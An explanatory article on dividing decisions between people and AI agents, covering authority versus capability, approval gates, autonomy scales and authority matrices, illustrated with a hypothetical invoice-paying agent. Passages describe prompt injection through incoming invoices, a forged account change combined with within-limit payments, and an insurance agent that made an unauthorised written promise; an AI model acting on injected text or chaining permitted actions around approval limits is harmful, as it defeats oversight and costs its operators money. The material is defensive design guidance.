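# Dividing Decisions Between Humans and AI Agents: Graded Authority and Approval

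## Authority, capability and autonomy in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions to complete a task, as well as producing text. An agent asked about an overdue invoice may look up the supplier, correct a bank detail, send an email and pay the bill, whereas a chatbot would only write a reply. Someone therefore has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which only people may take. Organisations usually do this by grading the agent's authority for each kind of action, recording the grades in a table, and building approval steps that hold back any action the agent may not take alone.

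Experts do not agree on exactly what makes something an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists common features instead: agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal a user has set.

### How a model's output becomes an action

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which only produces output. To do anything else, an agent needs tools, which are pieces of software that the model can request by name, such as a database query or a payment service. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, with the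 tool's name and inputs. A separate program, normally the developer's own application, reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model. The model then outputs another request or a final answer.

A hypothetical agent that handles a company's supplier invoices can read invoices, edit supplier records, email suppliers, make payments and delete duplicates. To pay a stationery bill of €1,800, the model outputs a request that names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the amount. The money moves only when the application passes this request to the bank. This makes an approval step possible, because the application can first compare the amount with a limit, hold the request until the finance manager answers, or refuse it.

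A company cannot always intervene between an agent requesting an operation and the operation running. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the request and the result together, after the operation has run. A company that wants a person to approve every such operation may have to leave the tool switched off.

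Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a guide for security teams that use AI agents, groups actions with similar consequences into five action classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. The invoice agent's five activities match these classes. The company can restore an edited supplier record but cannot unsend an email, which is reason enough to decide about each class separately.

### Capability, authority, autonomy and accountability

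An agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, while its authority is what someone entitled to give permission has allowed it to do. Companies already apply this distinction to their staff. A junior employee may understand a contract and be able to sign it, but not be entitled to commit the company.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, draw the same parallel and turn it into a procedure. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets a ceiling. They then choose how much to allow, which may be well below that ceiling, based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who will answer for them. ExxonMobil's reviewers rated the capability of one of the company's own data engineering agents as high but deliberately held it to a lower level in use.

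Norms and the fear of consequences often stop people from doing things they are able but not permitted to do. Software needs explicit controls. If the invoice agent holds a credential that opens the whole payment system, it can pay anyone any amount unless a check stops it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, Bucci and Lu warn that the distinction between capability and authority disappears where such controls are missing. Even if the agent pays the right supplier the right sum, it exceeds its authority if nobody allowed it to pay. It can also do damage while staying within its authority if that authority was too broad.

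Autonomy is how independently an agent may use its authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. Another agent has many tools and can do far more, but its autonomy is low because it stops to ask its user for feedback before continuing. Feng and colleagues call the range of things an agent can do its "agency" and use "capability" for how well it performs, for instance on benchmark tests. Their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision and is not determined by how good the model is, holds with either set of terms.

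Published frameworks use these words differently. Zeltser separates authority from autonomy, as described above. IMDA combines authority and capability under "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions make possible, and contrasts that with autonomy. Combining them does no harm where the technical permissions exactly match what the company meant to allow. But if the invoice agent has written instructions to pay only invoices up to €2,000, while its credential works for any sum, then paying a larger invoice is within its capability but outside its authority. A single measure of "action-space" would hide this difference, which an auditor needs to find.

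Accountability is the duty to answer for what the agent does, and it stays with people. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) describes how One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty agents, puts no agent into use without a named business owner who answers for the outcomes. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial accounts, while a finance specialist on the data team built it and maintained it day to day.

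The person accountable for an agent therefore need not be the person who approves its actions. In the invoice company, the finance manager might have authority to approve payments, while the chief financial officer might answer for the agent as a whole. If the company later lets the agent pay more invoices on its own, the chief financial officer still answers for every payment, but people will have reviewed fewer of them beforehand.

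### Delegation

Bucci and Lu trace all of an agent's authority to a principal, a person or organisation that holds the right to act and delegates it by permitting another party to use it. The principal normally delegates less authority than it holds. For example, a chief financial officer who can commit the company to millions may delegate to the agent only the payment of matched invoices up to €2,000.

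The principal can also revoke the grant, or set it to expire on a date or when a task is complete. The software that checks each request must be informed that the grant has ended, or the agent will keep acting on it. Even then, an action such as a payment may already be under way when the grant ends. Bucci and Lu advise organisations to decide in advance whether such an action may finish.

An organisation that delegates a task to an AI agent remains responsible for it. Zheng and colleagues hold the organisation accountable even at their highest level of autonomy, where agents act within set policies and nobody supervises individual steps. For this accountability to work in practice, the organisation has to know whose authority an agent was using when it acted. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper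 from the US standards agency NIST, proposes tying agents to specific user identities for this purpose. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority that links the acting agent back to that user.

Bucci and Lu consider an agent a worse delegate than a person in one respect. People who are unsure of the limits of their authority can interpret them, ask, or decline to act, whereas an automated system acts as far as its rules permit. This contrast is overstated for agents built on language models, since Feng and colleagues describe agents that stop to consult their users. But a company cannot count on an agent to stop at the right moment, so it has to spell out limits that it might leave unstated for an experienced employee.

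### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

A person in the loop approves an agent's action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the action and can stop it. A person can also review actions after the agent has taken them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant position, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and looks at results in aggregate.

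The picture of a loop is vague, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose asking instead what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop and works as a gate if the action cannot go ahead, but is on the loop and works as a switch if it goes ahead anyway.

Suppose the invoice agent prepares a payment of €6,000 while the finance manager is at lunch. Under an approval rule, the payment waits for the manager's approval. Under a veto window, the payment goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time, so the supplier gets paid. The two arrangements may look nearly identical on screen, and an attentive manager would get the same result from either, but the results differ when the manager is absent or overloaded. Baum and Laux point out that an influential older scale of automation treats the move from approval to veto as one more step on a continuum,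 although that step changes the kind of role the person has.

Whether a review happens before the payment goes out matters more than how long after the decision it happens. The company could queue a week's payments and release them on Friday, after the manager has checked the list. The manager could then still stop any of them, even though the agent made its decisions days earlier. If the payments go out daily and the manager reads a log on Friday, the review can only affect what happens next. The manager can lower a limit, withdraw a grant or ask a supplier for the money back. Baum and Laux class the Friday log as a delayed form of being on the loop. It seems safer to give it a separate name, because it cannot stop the payment under review.

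Baum and Laux also describe a form of control that people exercise before the agent runs, by setting limits on what it may do. Granting authority is one example. They think this form of control may still work when agents act too fast or too often for anyone to check individual actions.

The same person can hold several of these positions at once. The finance manager might approve large payments, watch changes to supplier records as they happen, and read a monthly list of deleted duplicates. The manager is "in the loop" only for the large payments, so the term needs to be tied to a specific decision.

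### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help to train the system. A supplier could honestly mean one of these while its customer understands another. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare indiscriminate use of the phrase to greenwashing, because it implies safety without any examination of what the oversight consists of.

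The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there always be a human in the loop with the power to deny tool calls. It does not require any particular form of interaction, and it is unclear about which actions need a person. One passage recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" and another for "sensitive operations", but the draft does not define "sensitive". The prompts go to the user, who in the invoice company might be a purchasing assistant who asked the agent to chase a late bill and has no right to approve payments.

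A complete approval rule states who decides, on which action, when, and with what power. For example, the finance manager approves every payment above €2,000 before the application sends it to the bank, and may refuse it. If the rule covers payments but not edits to supplier records, the agent can enter a wrong account number, and the manager may then approve a correct amount to the wrong account. If the manager sees the payment only after the bank has the instruction, the manager is reviewing it rather than approving it.

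Even well-informed experts can lack the power to refuse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists common mistaken assumptions about oversight, including the belief that human operators have authority to decide. It gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

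A person can also have the power to decide and not use it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval gate provides no oversight at all if people pass it routinely. That may be slightly too strict, since even a routine gate delays the action and records who approved it. But the main point is right, because a company can show that a manager clicked "approve" four hundred times last month without knowing whether the manager read any of the requests.

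### The term "sovereignty matrix"

Once a company has settled these questions for each kind of action, it can record the answers in an authority matrix. This is a table that shows how much the agent may decide, within what limits, who approves the action, and who is accountable for it. The table is occasionally called a "sovereignty matrix", but that term has no standard definition, so a reader who finds it in a policy or sales document has to check the table itself to see what it covers.

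Authority matrices are related to some tables with more familiar names. A delegation-of-authority matrix lists which posts in a company may commit it, and up to what sum, while a decision-rights matrix sets out who decides what. Among tables made for AI agents, the *Security Autonomy Matrix* is closely related. It has one row for each workflow, and Zeltser notes that it could also record decisions about an agent that pays invoices. The AI Decision Matrix of Sebastian and colleagues instead sorts decisions by how ambiguous and risky they are, to help leaders judge how people and AI should share them. It could guide a company in filling in an authority matrix, but it does not record what any particular agent may do.

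In AI policy, "sovereignty" usually refers to states, which is a separate matter from whether a finance manager must approve a payment. Stanford FSI's policy memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes countries that want control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) report in *Programmable Sovereignty* that the dominant view measures a state's sovereignty by how far it builds, owns and can reproduce the technology that AI depends on. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of what technology companies sell under the label, acknowledges that the term is ambiguous even in this sense.

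The word "sovereignty" is sometimes applied to individuals. *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, warns that agents which take high-stakes actions without explicit authorisation erode the user's "operational sovereignty", meaning authorship of their own decisions. This usage at least assigns sovereignty to the human. An agent's authority is always delegated by a person, who can revoke it.

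## Scales that rank how much an AI system decides

Engineers ranked the autonomy of machines long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. People then tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the levels as an answer to that view.

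### Ten levels and four stages

In condensed form, the ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
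7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it selects the matter for reporting.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The middle of the scale matters most for approvals. Suppose the invoice agent is handling a €6,000 bill. At level 4 it recommends payment, and the finance manager enters the payment in the bank's system. At level 5 the agent has already prepared the payment, and the manager's approval sends it. The manager can refuse in either case, but a manager who enters the account number by hand may notice that it differs from last month's, and one-click approval removes that incidental check.

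At level 6 the manager has a limited time to veto the payment before it is sent, while at level 7 the manager learns of it only after it has reached the bank. The length of the veto window matters as much as the level. If the window is five minutes and the manager is in a meeting, level 6 gives the manager no more power than level 7. A window of three working days gives almost anyone time to object, although the payment still goes through if the manager overlooks the notice.

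The ten levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes who carries out the action. At level 6, the system stops waiting for approval and acts unless the person objects in time. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the person afterwards. A company might want an agent to offer three payment dates, wait for approval of one, and report back once it has paid. No single level describes this arrangement, which combines parts of levels 3, 5 and 7.

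In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invoice agent might collect bills from an inbox and compare them with purchase orders without anyone watching, then recommend which to pay, and pay only after someone approves. It would be highly automated in the first two stages and much less so in the last two. The researchers wanted designers to choose these levels mainly by how they affect people's performance.

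The four stages also show how an approval can depend on work that nobody has checked. For example, a manager who approves a payment to a wrong account number has full power over the payment but relies on information that the agent gathered alone.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the four stages refine the levels but still imply that full automation is the goal. This seems too harsh, because Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens ask how far to automate each function, and partial automation is an acceptable answer. Shneiderman's claim about the influence of the original list is better supported. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and the six levels of driving automation from the US Society of Automotive Engineers also form a single scale.

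### Levels for AI agents

Feng and colleagues rank an AI agent by the role its user plays. They illustrate the five roles with the same agent and the same request, changing only how the user and agent divide the work. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the browser while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. The two can work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant, who can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control or edit the work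 directly.

At L4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, chooses its own datasets, and stops only when it needs something like a password or a decision the user has reserved. At L5 the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

The name "approver" can mislead, because the user approves less at L4 than at L1. An L1 agent may propose actions but carries out none until the user agrees. An L4 agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reliably recognise the consequential ones. In their example, the user lists in advance the actions that need approval, which covers only those the user thought of.

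Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request. This can be another AI agent, so the approver at L4 might be software. An organisation that needs a particular person's approval has to require it separately.

They propose using their levels to issue autonomy certificates. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would run private tests and issue a digital certificate showing the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the invoice company gave its agent a new tool for editing the supplier database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although the body could review a small change quickly.

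To find an agent's level, a tester would first run it on a set of tasks without help and rate it L5 if it reached a chosen success rate. If it fell short, a standby user would give approvals and refusals, then advice, then closer help until the agent succeeded. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is not quite the certificate's purpose. A buyer could not tell from an L3 certificate whether the agent is bad at the job without advice or very able but built by its developer to consult people.

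A lower level of autonomy does not guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval first, and conclude that the risks are similar if the approval is easy to give.

Zheng and colleagues think Feng's roles lack a procedure for assessing what an agent can do and what harm might follow. Their framework for ExxonMobil therefore has two scales. On the capability scale, C1 models return a result when called, and C2 systems can advise people. C3 agents can complete a defined task with tools, C4 agents can plan open-ended work from a goal, and C5 agents can run an entire operation.

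The second scale ranks how much autonomy an agent is allowed. At A1 a person does the task and calls on the agent for single steps, and at A2 the agent only makes recommendations. At A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones, and at A5 they set only policies. An agent's autonomy level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can operate at A3 or below. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

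ExxonMobil runs two systems one level below their caps. One, a data engineering agent, finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its component agents reaches only C3, but a supervising component links them to find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so reviewers rated the whole system C4. The company allows it A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt downstream data.

The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and they cannot correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

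The cap is questionable at the bottom of the scale. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent works unsupervised despite its very limited abilities. If reviewers rated it C1, the cap would limit it to A1, where it could run only when a person called it. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. Their capability scale mostly measures skill in reasoning and planning, but the calculator is safe to leave unsupervised because it can affect so little.

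In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), Safin and Balta of the fortiss institute in Munich adapt Feng's five roles for autonomy and add a separate five-level scale for "agency", meaning what the system can perceive and affect. "Reach" is a less ambiguous name for this.

An agent with reach L1 works only on text that people give it. L2 adds safe local tools, and L3 adds read-only access to outside sources. At L4 the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and at L5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, including payments. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if the finance manager approved it.

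Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent does alone, the less it should be able to affect, because people have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run almost unattended, while one that updates official records may be acceptable if a person starts each step. They draw curves through combinations of autonomy and reach that they consider equally workable, but the curves are sketches with no formula behind them, so a company cannot use them to calculate where its own agent belongs.

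One example is a system that sorts incoming documents for a public body and emails each one to the responsible department. Its designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but dropped this check as the sorting became more accurate. The system now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence falls below a threshold, so it operates at autonomy L5 for some documents and L4 for others.

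Safin and Balta rate these emails as reach L4, partly because the recipients can correct a misdirected document. That is reasonable when the recipients are colleagues in another department, but if a confidential email goes to the wrong supplier, the company cannot undo the disclosure. The same email tool can therefore have a different reach depending on who receives the message.

### Where approval falls on each scale

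The table compares where each scale places a person's approval of every action, and what its level 5 means.

| Scale | A person approves each action | Meaning of level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 5 | The computer acts if the person approves |
| Feng and colleagues, L1 to L5 | L1; at L4 the user deals only with obstacles and consequential actions | The user watches and can only switch the agent off |
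| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy, A1 to A5 | A3, which also admits unapproved actions if people can reverse them or limit the harm | People set policies and approve no individual actions |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability, C1 to C5 | No level, because the scale ranks ability | The agent can run an entire operation |
| Safin and Balta, autonomy, L1 to L5 | L1 if a person orders each step; L4 covers approval of consequential actions | The agent runs alone, and a person monitors it and can intervene |
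| Safin and Balta, reach, L1 to L5 | No level, because the scale ranks what the agent can affect | The agent can make changes that are costly to undo |

Even the two scales that share Feng's role names differ at their highest level. Safin and Balta let the observer intervene, while Feng and colleagues let the observer use only an off-switch.

What a supplier means by a "level 4" agent depends on the scale. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent would only recommend a payment. On Feng's, it would work alone until it reached an obstacle or a consequential action. At A4 it could make irreversible payments that nobody had approved, and at reach L4 it could prepare payments but not send them. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* has its own five levels. A contract or policy that refers to a level therefore has to name the scale, though it would be better to describe the arrangement in words.

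A single number is a poor description of the invoice agent's authority, which can differ from task to task. Suppose the agent reads invoices and reports this only if asked. It pays matched invoices up to €2,000 and lists them each Friday, but waits for approval before paying anything larger. Its changes to supplier records take effect after an hour unless the finance manager stops them. It also deletes duplicates and sends the manager a monthly list of them.

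On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, reading is at level 8, small payments and deletions at 7, record changes at 6, and large payments at 5. Averaging these levels would make no sense, because the scale ranks them without defining the distance between them. Calling the whole agent "level 7" would leave out the approval of large payments, and calling it "level 5" would suggest that somebody approves the small ones.

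Reviewers could also disagree about how to rate small payments on ExxonMobil's scale. Large payments fit A3. Small ones seem to fit A4, because nobody approves them and the company may not be able to recover the money. But a reviewer who thought the €2,000 limit was enough to contain the harm could rate them A3 too.

Feng's L4 fits the agent fairly well because the company has specified in advance which actions need approval. But it would fit equally well if the approval limit were €200,000, and none of the five roles matches the one-hour veto window.

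### Objections to ranking autonomy

Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate axes and argues that good design can provide plenty of both. He disputes what a single scale between them implies, that more of one means less of the other. A phone camera, for example, sets the exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the person frames the picture and can tap the screen to correct the focus.

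Shneiderman compares four ways to give a patient morphine. A simple drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated pump could set doses from sensor readings without asking the patient. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and has a hospital centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

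Shneiderman thinks high human control is wrong for some situations. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it. Some controls should also restrict people. Pilots can engage reverse thrust on a jet only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. The invoice company could likewise set a payment limit that even the finance manager could not override.

Someone who favours levels could answer part of this by splitting up the decisions and giving each its own level. In a lift, another of Shneiderman's examples, the passenger chooses the floor and the machine runs the motor. The pain pump is harder to split, since the patient's squeeze, the sensor readings and the lockout together determine one dose. But Shneiderman's alternative is no easier to apply. The paper lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, so a company cannot yet use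 the two axes to measure how much control its finance manager has.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that engineers use the level of autonomy both to measure a machine's performance and to divide tasks. They would start from interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other to do a job. For example, the finance manager may know that the company is disputing a delivery, while the agent knows which purchase order it matched to the bill. If the company moves payments from level 5 to level 7, it removes the approval step, where the manager would have mentioned the dispute. The agent then works with less information, but the higher level shows only that it has more freedom.

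The critics disagree on a remedy. Johnson and colleagues want machines to work more like teammates, while Shneiderman rejects that idea and wants designers to treat computers as tools that support human activity.

The level assigned to a system can also stop matching how people use it. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, point to credit-scoring algorithms that lenders classified as decision support. Reviewers deferred to the scores more and more, until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions. Doctors have also sometimes given diagnostic systems more influence than anyone intended, even though the systems were still officially classified as advisory.

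Engin and Hand would instead track three things continuously: who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs, and how responsibility is distributed. Organisations would tighten oversight when a system approached a threshold, such as the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. A hospital could watch for such a shift by measuring how often clinicians override a diagnostic system.

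The invoice company could count refusals in the same way. If the finance manager refused one payment in twenty in January and none after June, the payments might still officially be at level 5. But the count alone would not show whether the agent had improved or the manager had stopped reading the requests. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of approved payments.

Engin and Hand accept that people need categories to make decisions. Lenders already combine categories with a continuous measure: they score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy or their willingness to take risks changes. Engin and Hand also warn that categories which change too quickly cause confusion, and acknowledge that measuring a system's position on each dimension is still difficult. Their argument gives good reason to review levels regularly, but less reason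 to abandon them.

### Assigning levels to single actions

Several of these objections are much weaker if a company assigns a level to each kind of action rather than to the agent as a whole. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, defends the original scale along similar lines. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and the book responds that this was never its purpose and that a set of levels can take many forms.

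A level is quite informative when it is attached to one action. If payments above €2,000 are at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the programmer knows that the application must hold them, the manager knows that an unanswered request will delay the supplier's payment, and an auditor knows to look for a record of approval. Conditions can make the rule more precise, as with the document system that requests expert input only when its confidence is low.

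The company still has to decide which level each action should have, because the scales do not determine this. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises criticisms collected by David Kaber, an engineering researcher, including that designers should not use some levels at all and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. For example, small payments would be at level 7 whether the chief financial officer was responsible for them or nobody was.

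It is also uncertain how well people will perform the role a level gives them. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning report that models based on levels were of little use for predicting performance in realistic simulator studies. Choosing level 5 ensures that the finance manager is asked about a payment, but it is not evidence that the manager will notice a bad one.

Setting a level for each action separately can also allow harmful combinations. Suppose a forged letter leads the invoice agent to change a supplier's account number, and the one-hour veto window passes while the manager is busy. The agent then pays a genuine bill of €1,900 to the new account. Both actions stay within their levels, but together they send the company's money to a thief without anyone's approval. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that links the two actions, such as requiring approval before any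 payment to an account changed in the past thirty days, whatever the amount.

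## What an authority matrix specifies

After choosing a level for each kind of action, a company needs to write the levels down, with the limits and names that go with them. Otherwise, as Zeltser observes, anyone who wants to know what the agents may do has to work it out from tool settings, procedures and the memory of whoever set them up. In a 2026 survey cited by Zeltser, 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy.

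Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* is the fullest published table for this purpose, although its sample rows all come from security work.

### The columns

The first column names the workflow, for example removing phishing messages from staff mailboxes, and the event that starts it. Only workflows where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse need a row. The next column gives an autonomy level for each class of action in the workflow, on a scale that Zeltser adapted from the levels of driving automation:

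| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does everything |
| L1, Advisory | The agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries out every action |
| L2, Supervised | The agent carries out each action after a person approves it |
| L3, Conditional | The agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards |

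Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the largest increase in authority, because L3 is the first level where the agent acts without someone approving each action. The scale has no level for a veto window. L3 is the closest fit, and the company has to describe the window elsewhere in the row.

The gate column records which actions a person approves in advance, can override while under way, or can roll back afterwards, and who may do each. Another column names the accountable person, who also decides whether to renew, raise or lower each level. Zeltser attaches this duty to a post so that it passes to the next holder. The residual risk column describes the harm that could still happen with the gate in place and the safeguard that limits it. The last column lists the events that reopen the decision and the date the row expires.

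One of Zeltser's sample rows covers old firewall rules, the settings that allow or block network traffic. Once a month, an agent looks for rules that have gone unused for 90 days. It may read freely (L4) and disable these rules on its own (L3), but an engineer has to approve each permanent removal (L2). The network security lead is accountable for the work. The agent could still disable a rule that an application needs, so every removal starts by disabling the rule without deleting it, so that someone can turn it back on. If the team traces an outage to a cleanup, that is a signal to lower the agent's authority to disable rules to L2. Two quarters without trouble would justify raising its authority over permanent removal to L3. The row expires after six months.

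When a row expires, every level above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row based on the agent's recent record. The drop applies even to reading, so someone would have to approve every look-up. Zeltser intends this friction to get the row renewed quickly. But people could also get used to approving hundreds of trivial requests without checking them, so a company might reasonably exempt low-risk reading.

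In Zeltser's summary of the guide for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, a phishing agent would lose its autonomy if, for example, it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change to the underlying model is also a reason to reconsider the agent's level of autonomy, because the agent earned that level with the old model.

### Sorting actions into classes

The five classes differ in the consequences of a mistake. A wrong read changes nothing, but it may expose private data. People can usually correct a wrong write once they notice it, though correcting it takes work. An agent can spend a budget before anyone checks, and a deletion may be permanent. Sending covers any message to someone outside the team that runs the agent, and spending covers credits and computing quota as well as money.

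Zeltser's test for telling a write from a deletion is to list every change an action makes in the system where the agent is working, then ask whether the agent could reverse each one there with the authority it already has. The action is a write if the agent could reverse every change, and a deletion otherwise.

Isolating a computer, for example, only cuts it off from the network. The agent can reconnect it in the same product, so isolation is a write. Killing a process (a running program) is a deletion because the contents of its memory are lost, even though the computer can start the program again.

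A backup does not change an action's class. Purging a mailbox is still a deletion even if an administrator can restore the messages from a saved copy. Zeltser argues that otherwise any team could reclassify a dangerous action by adding a recovery system, and the table would be wrong if that system failed. The backup belongs in the safeguards column, where it can justify a higher authority level. The same deletion can also have different levels in different workflows. An agent that restarts stuck services might kill processes without approval, while one that investigates suspicious programs should wait for approval, because killing a process destroys memory that may be the only evidence of an attack.

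The test is harder to apply to ordinary edits than these examples suggest. Zeltser counts editing a ticket as a write. But if the invoice agent overwrites a bank account number, the old number may survive only in the system's change history, which is a saved copy, so on a strict reading the edit is a deletion. The company can avoid this problem by having the agent add the new account as a separate entry and mark the old one inactive, since the agent can reverse both steps itself.

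Some actions belong to several classes. A command that pays a supplier and emails a confirmation both spends and sends, so the lower of the two levels applies. If spending is at L3 and sending is at L2, a person has to approve the whole command. Zeltser classes code by its effects, so a script that reads files, sends email and deletes records needs permission for all three classes. If nobody can predict what a script will do, every class it might affect stays at L2 or below, and a person inspects each run.

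The invoice agent reads invoices that arrive from outside the company every day, and attackers can hide instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection. When an agent reads such material, Zeltser advises keeping every costly or hard-to-reverse class at L2 or lower, or tightening the limits on what the agent can reach, change or spend.

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) divides actions differently, using a grid with three kinds of data access (read, write, or both) and three degrees of independence. Deleting counts as writing, and messages and money have no classes of their own. But Huang treats reading as a risk that needs its own limits. In one example, a financial fraud detection agent can only read data, but it is limited to 100,000 queries an hour and triggers an alert if it opens more than 50,000 customer records in a session.

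Subbarayalu's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* sorts eight actions, including "approve" and "delegate", into five authority levels. Level 5 reserves an action for people, the reverse of Zeltser's numbering. Subbarayalu describes an AI insurance agent that wrongly confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included a 5% downside rider. The agent had permission to read product information, but nobody had decided what it could promise. A human reviewer found the mistake three weeks later.

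That case suggests "send" is too broad a class for many businesses. An email telling a supplier that payment will arrive on Friday is routine, while an email accepting a price increase may bind the company. The two need separate entries even though the agent uses the same tool for both.

### Limits on single payments and on totals

An L3 grant has to state when the agent may act and how far it may go. A limit on each payment does little by itself to contain a loss. Suppose the invoice company cut its agent's limit from €2,000 to €500. It could still lose €5,000 to a batch of forged bills through ten payments of €500, each within the limit.

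*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) uses the term "cumulative sum violation" for actions that each comply with the rules but together break a limit. Its example is a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 a day in total. Three $90 purchases would each stay within the per-purchase limit but together exceed the daily one. Software that checks each purchase in isolation would allow all three.

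To enforce a cumulative limit, the software has to keep a running total. Let S be the amount the agent has already spent in the period, a the amount it now requests, and L the limit. The application holds the payment if

S + a > L.

With a daily limit of €2,500, the first five payments of €500 go through. The sixth would bring the total to €3,000, so the application holds it for approval. The company has then lost €2,500 to the forged bills rather than €5,000.

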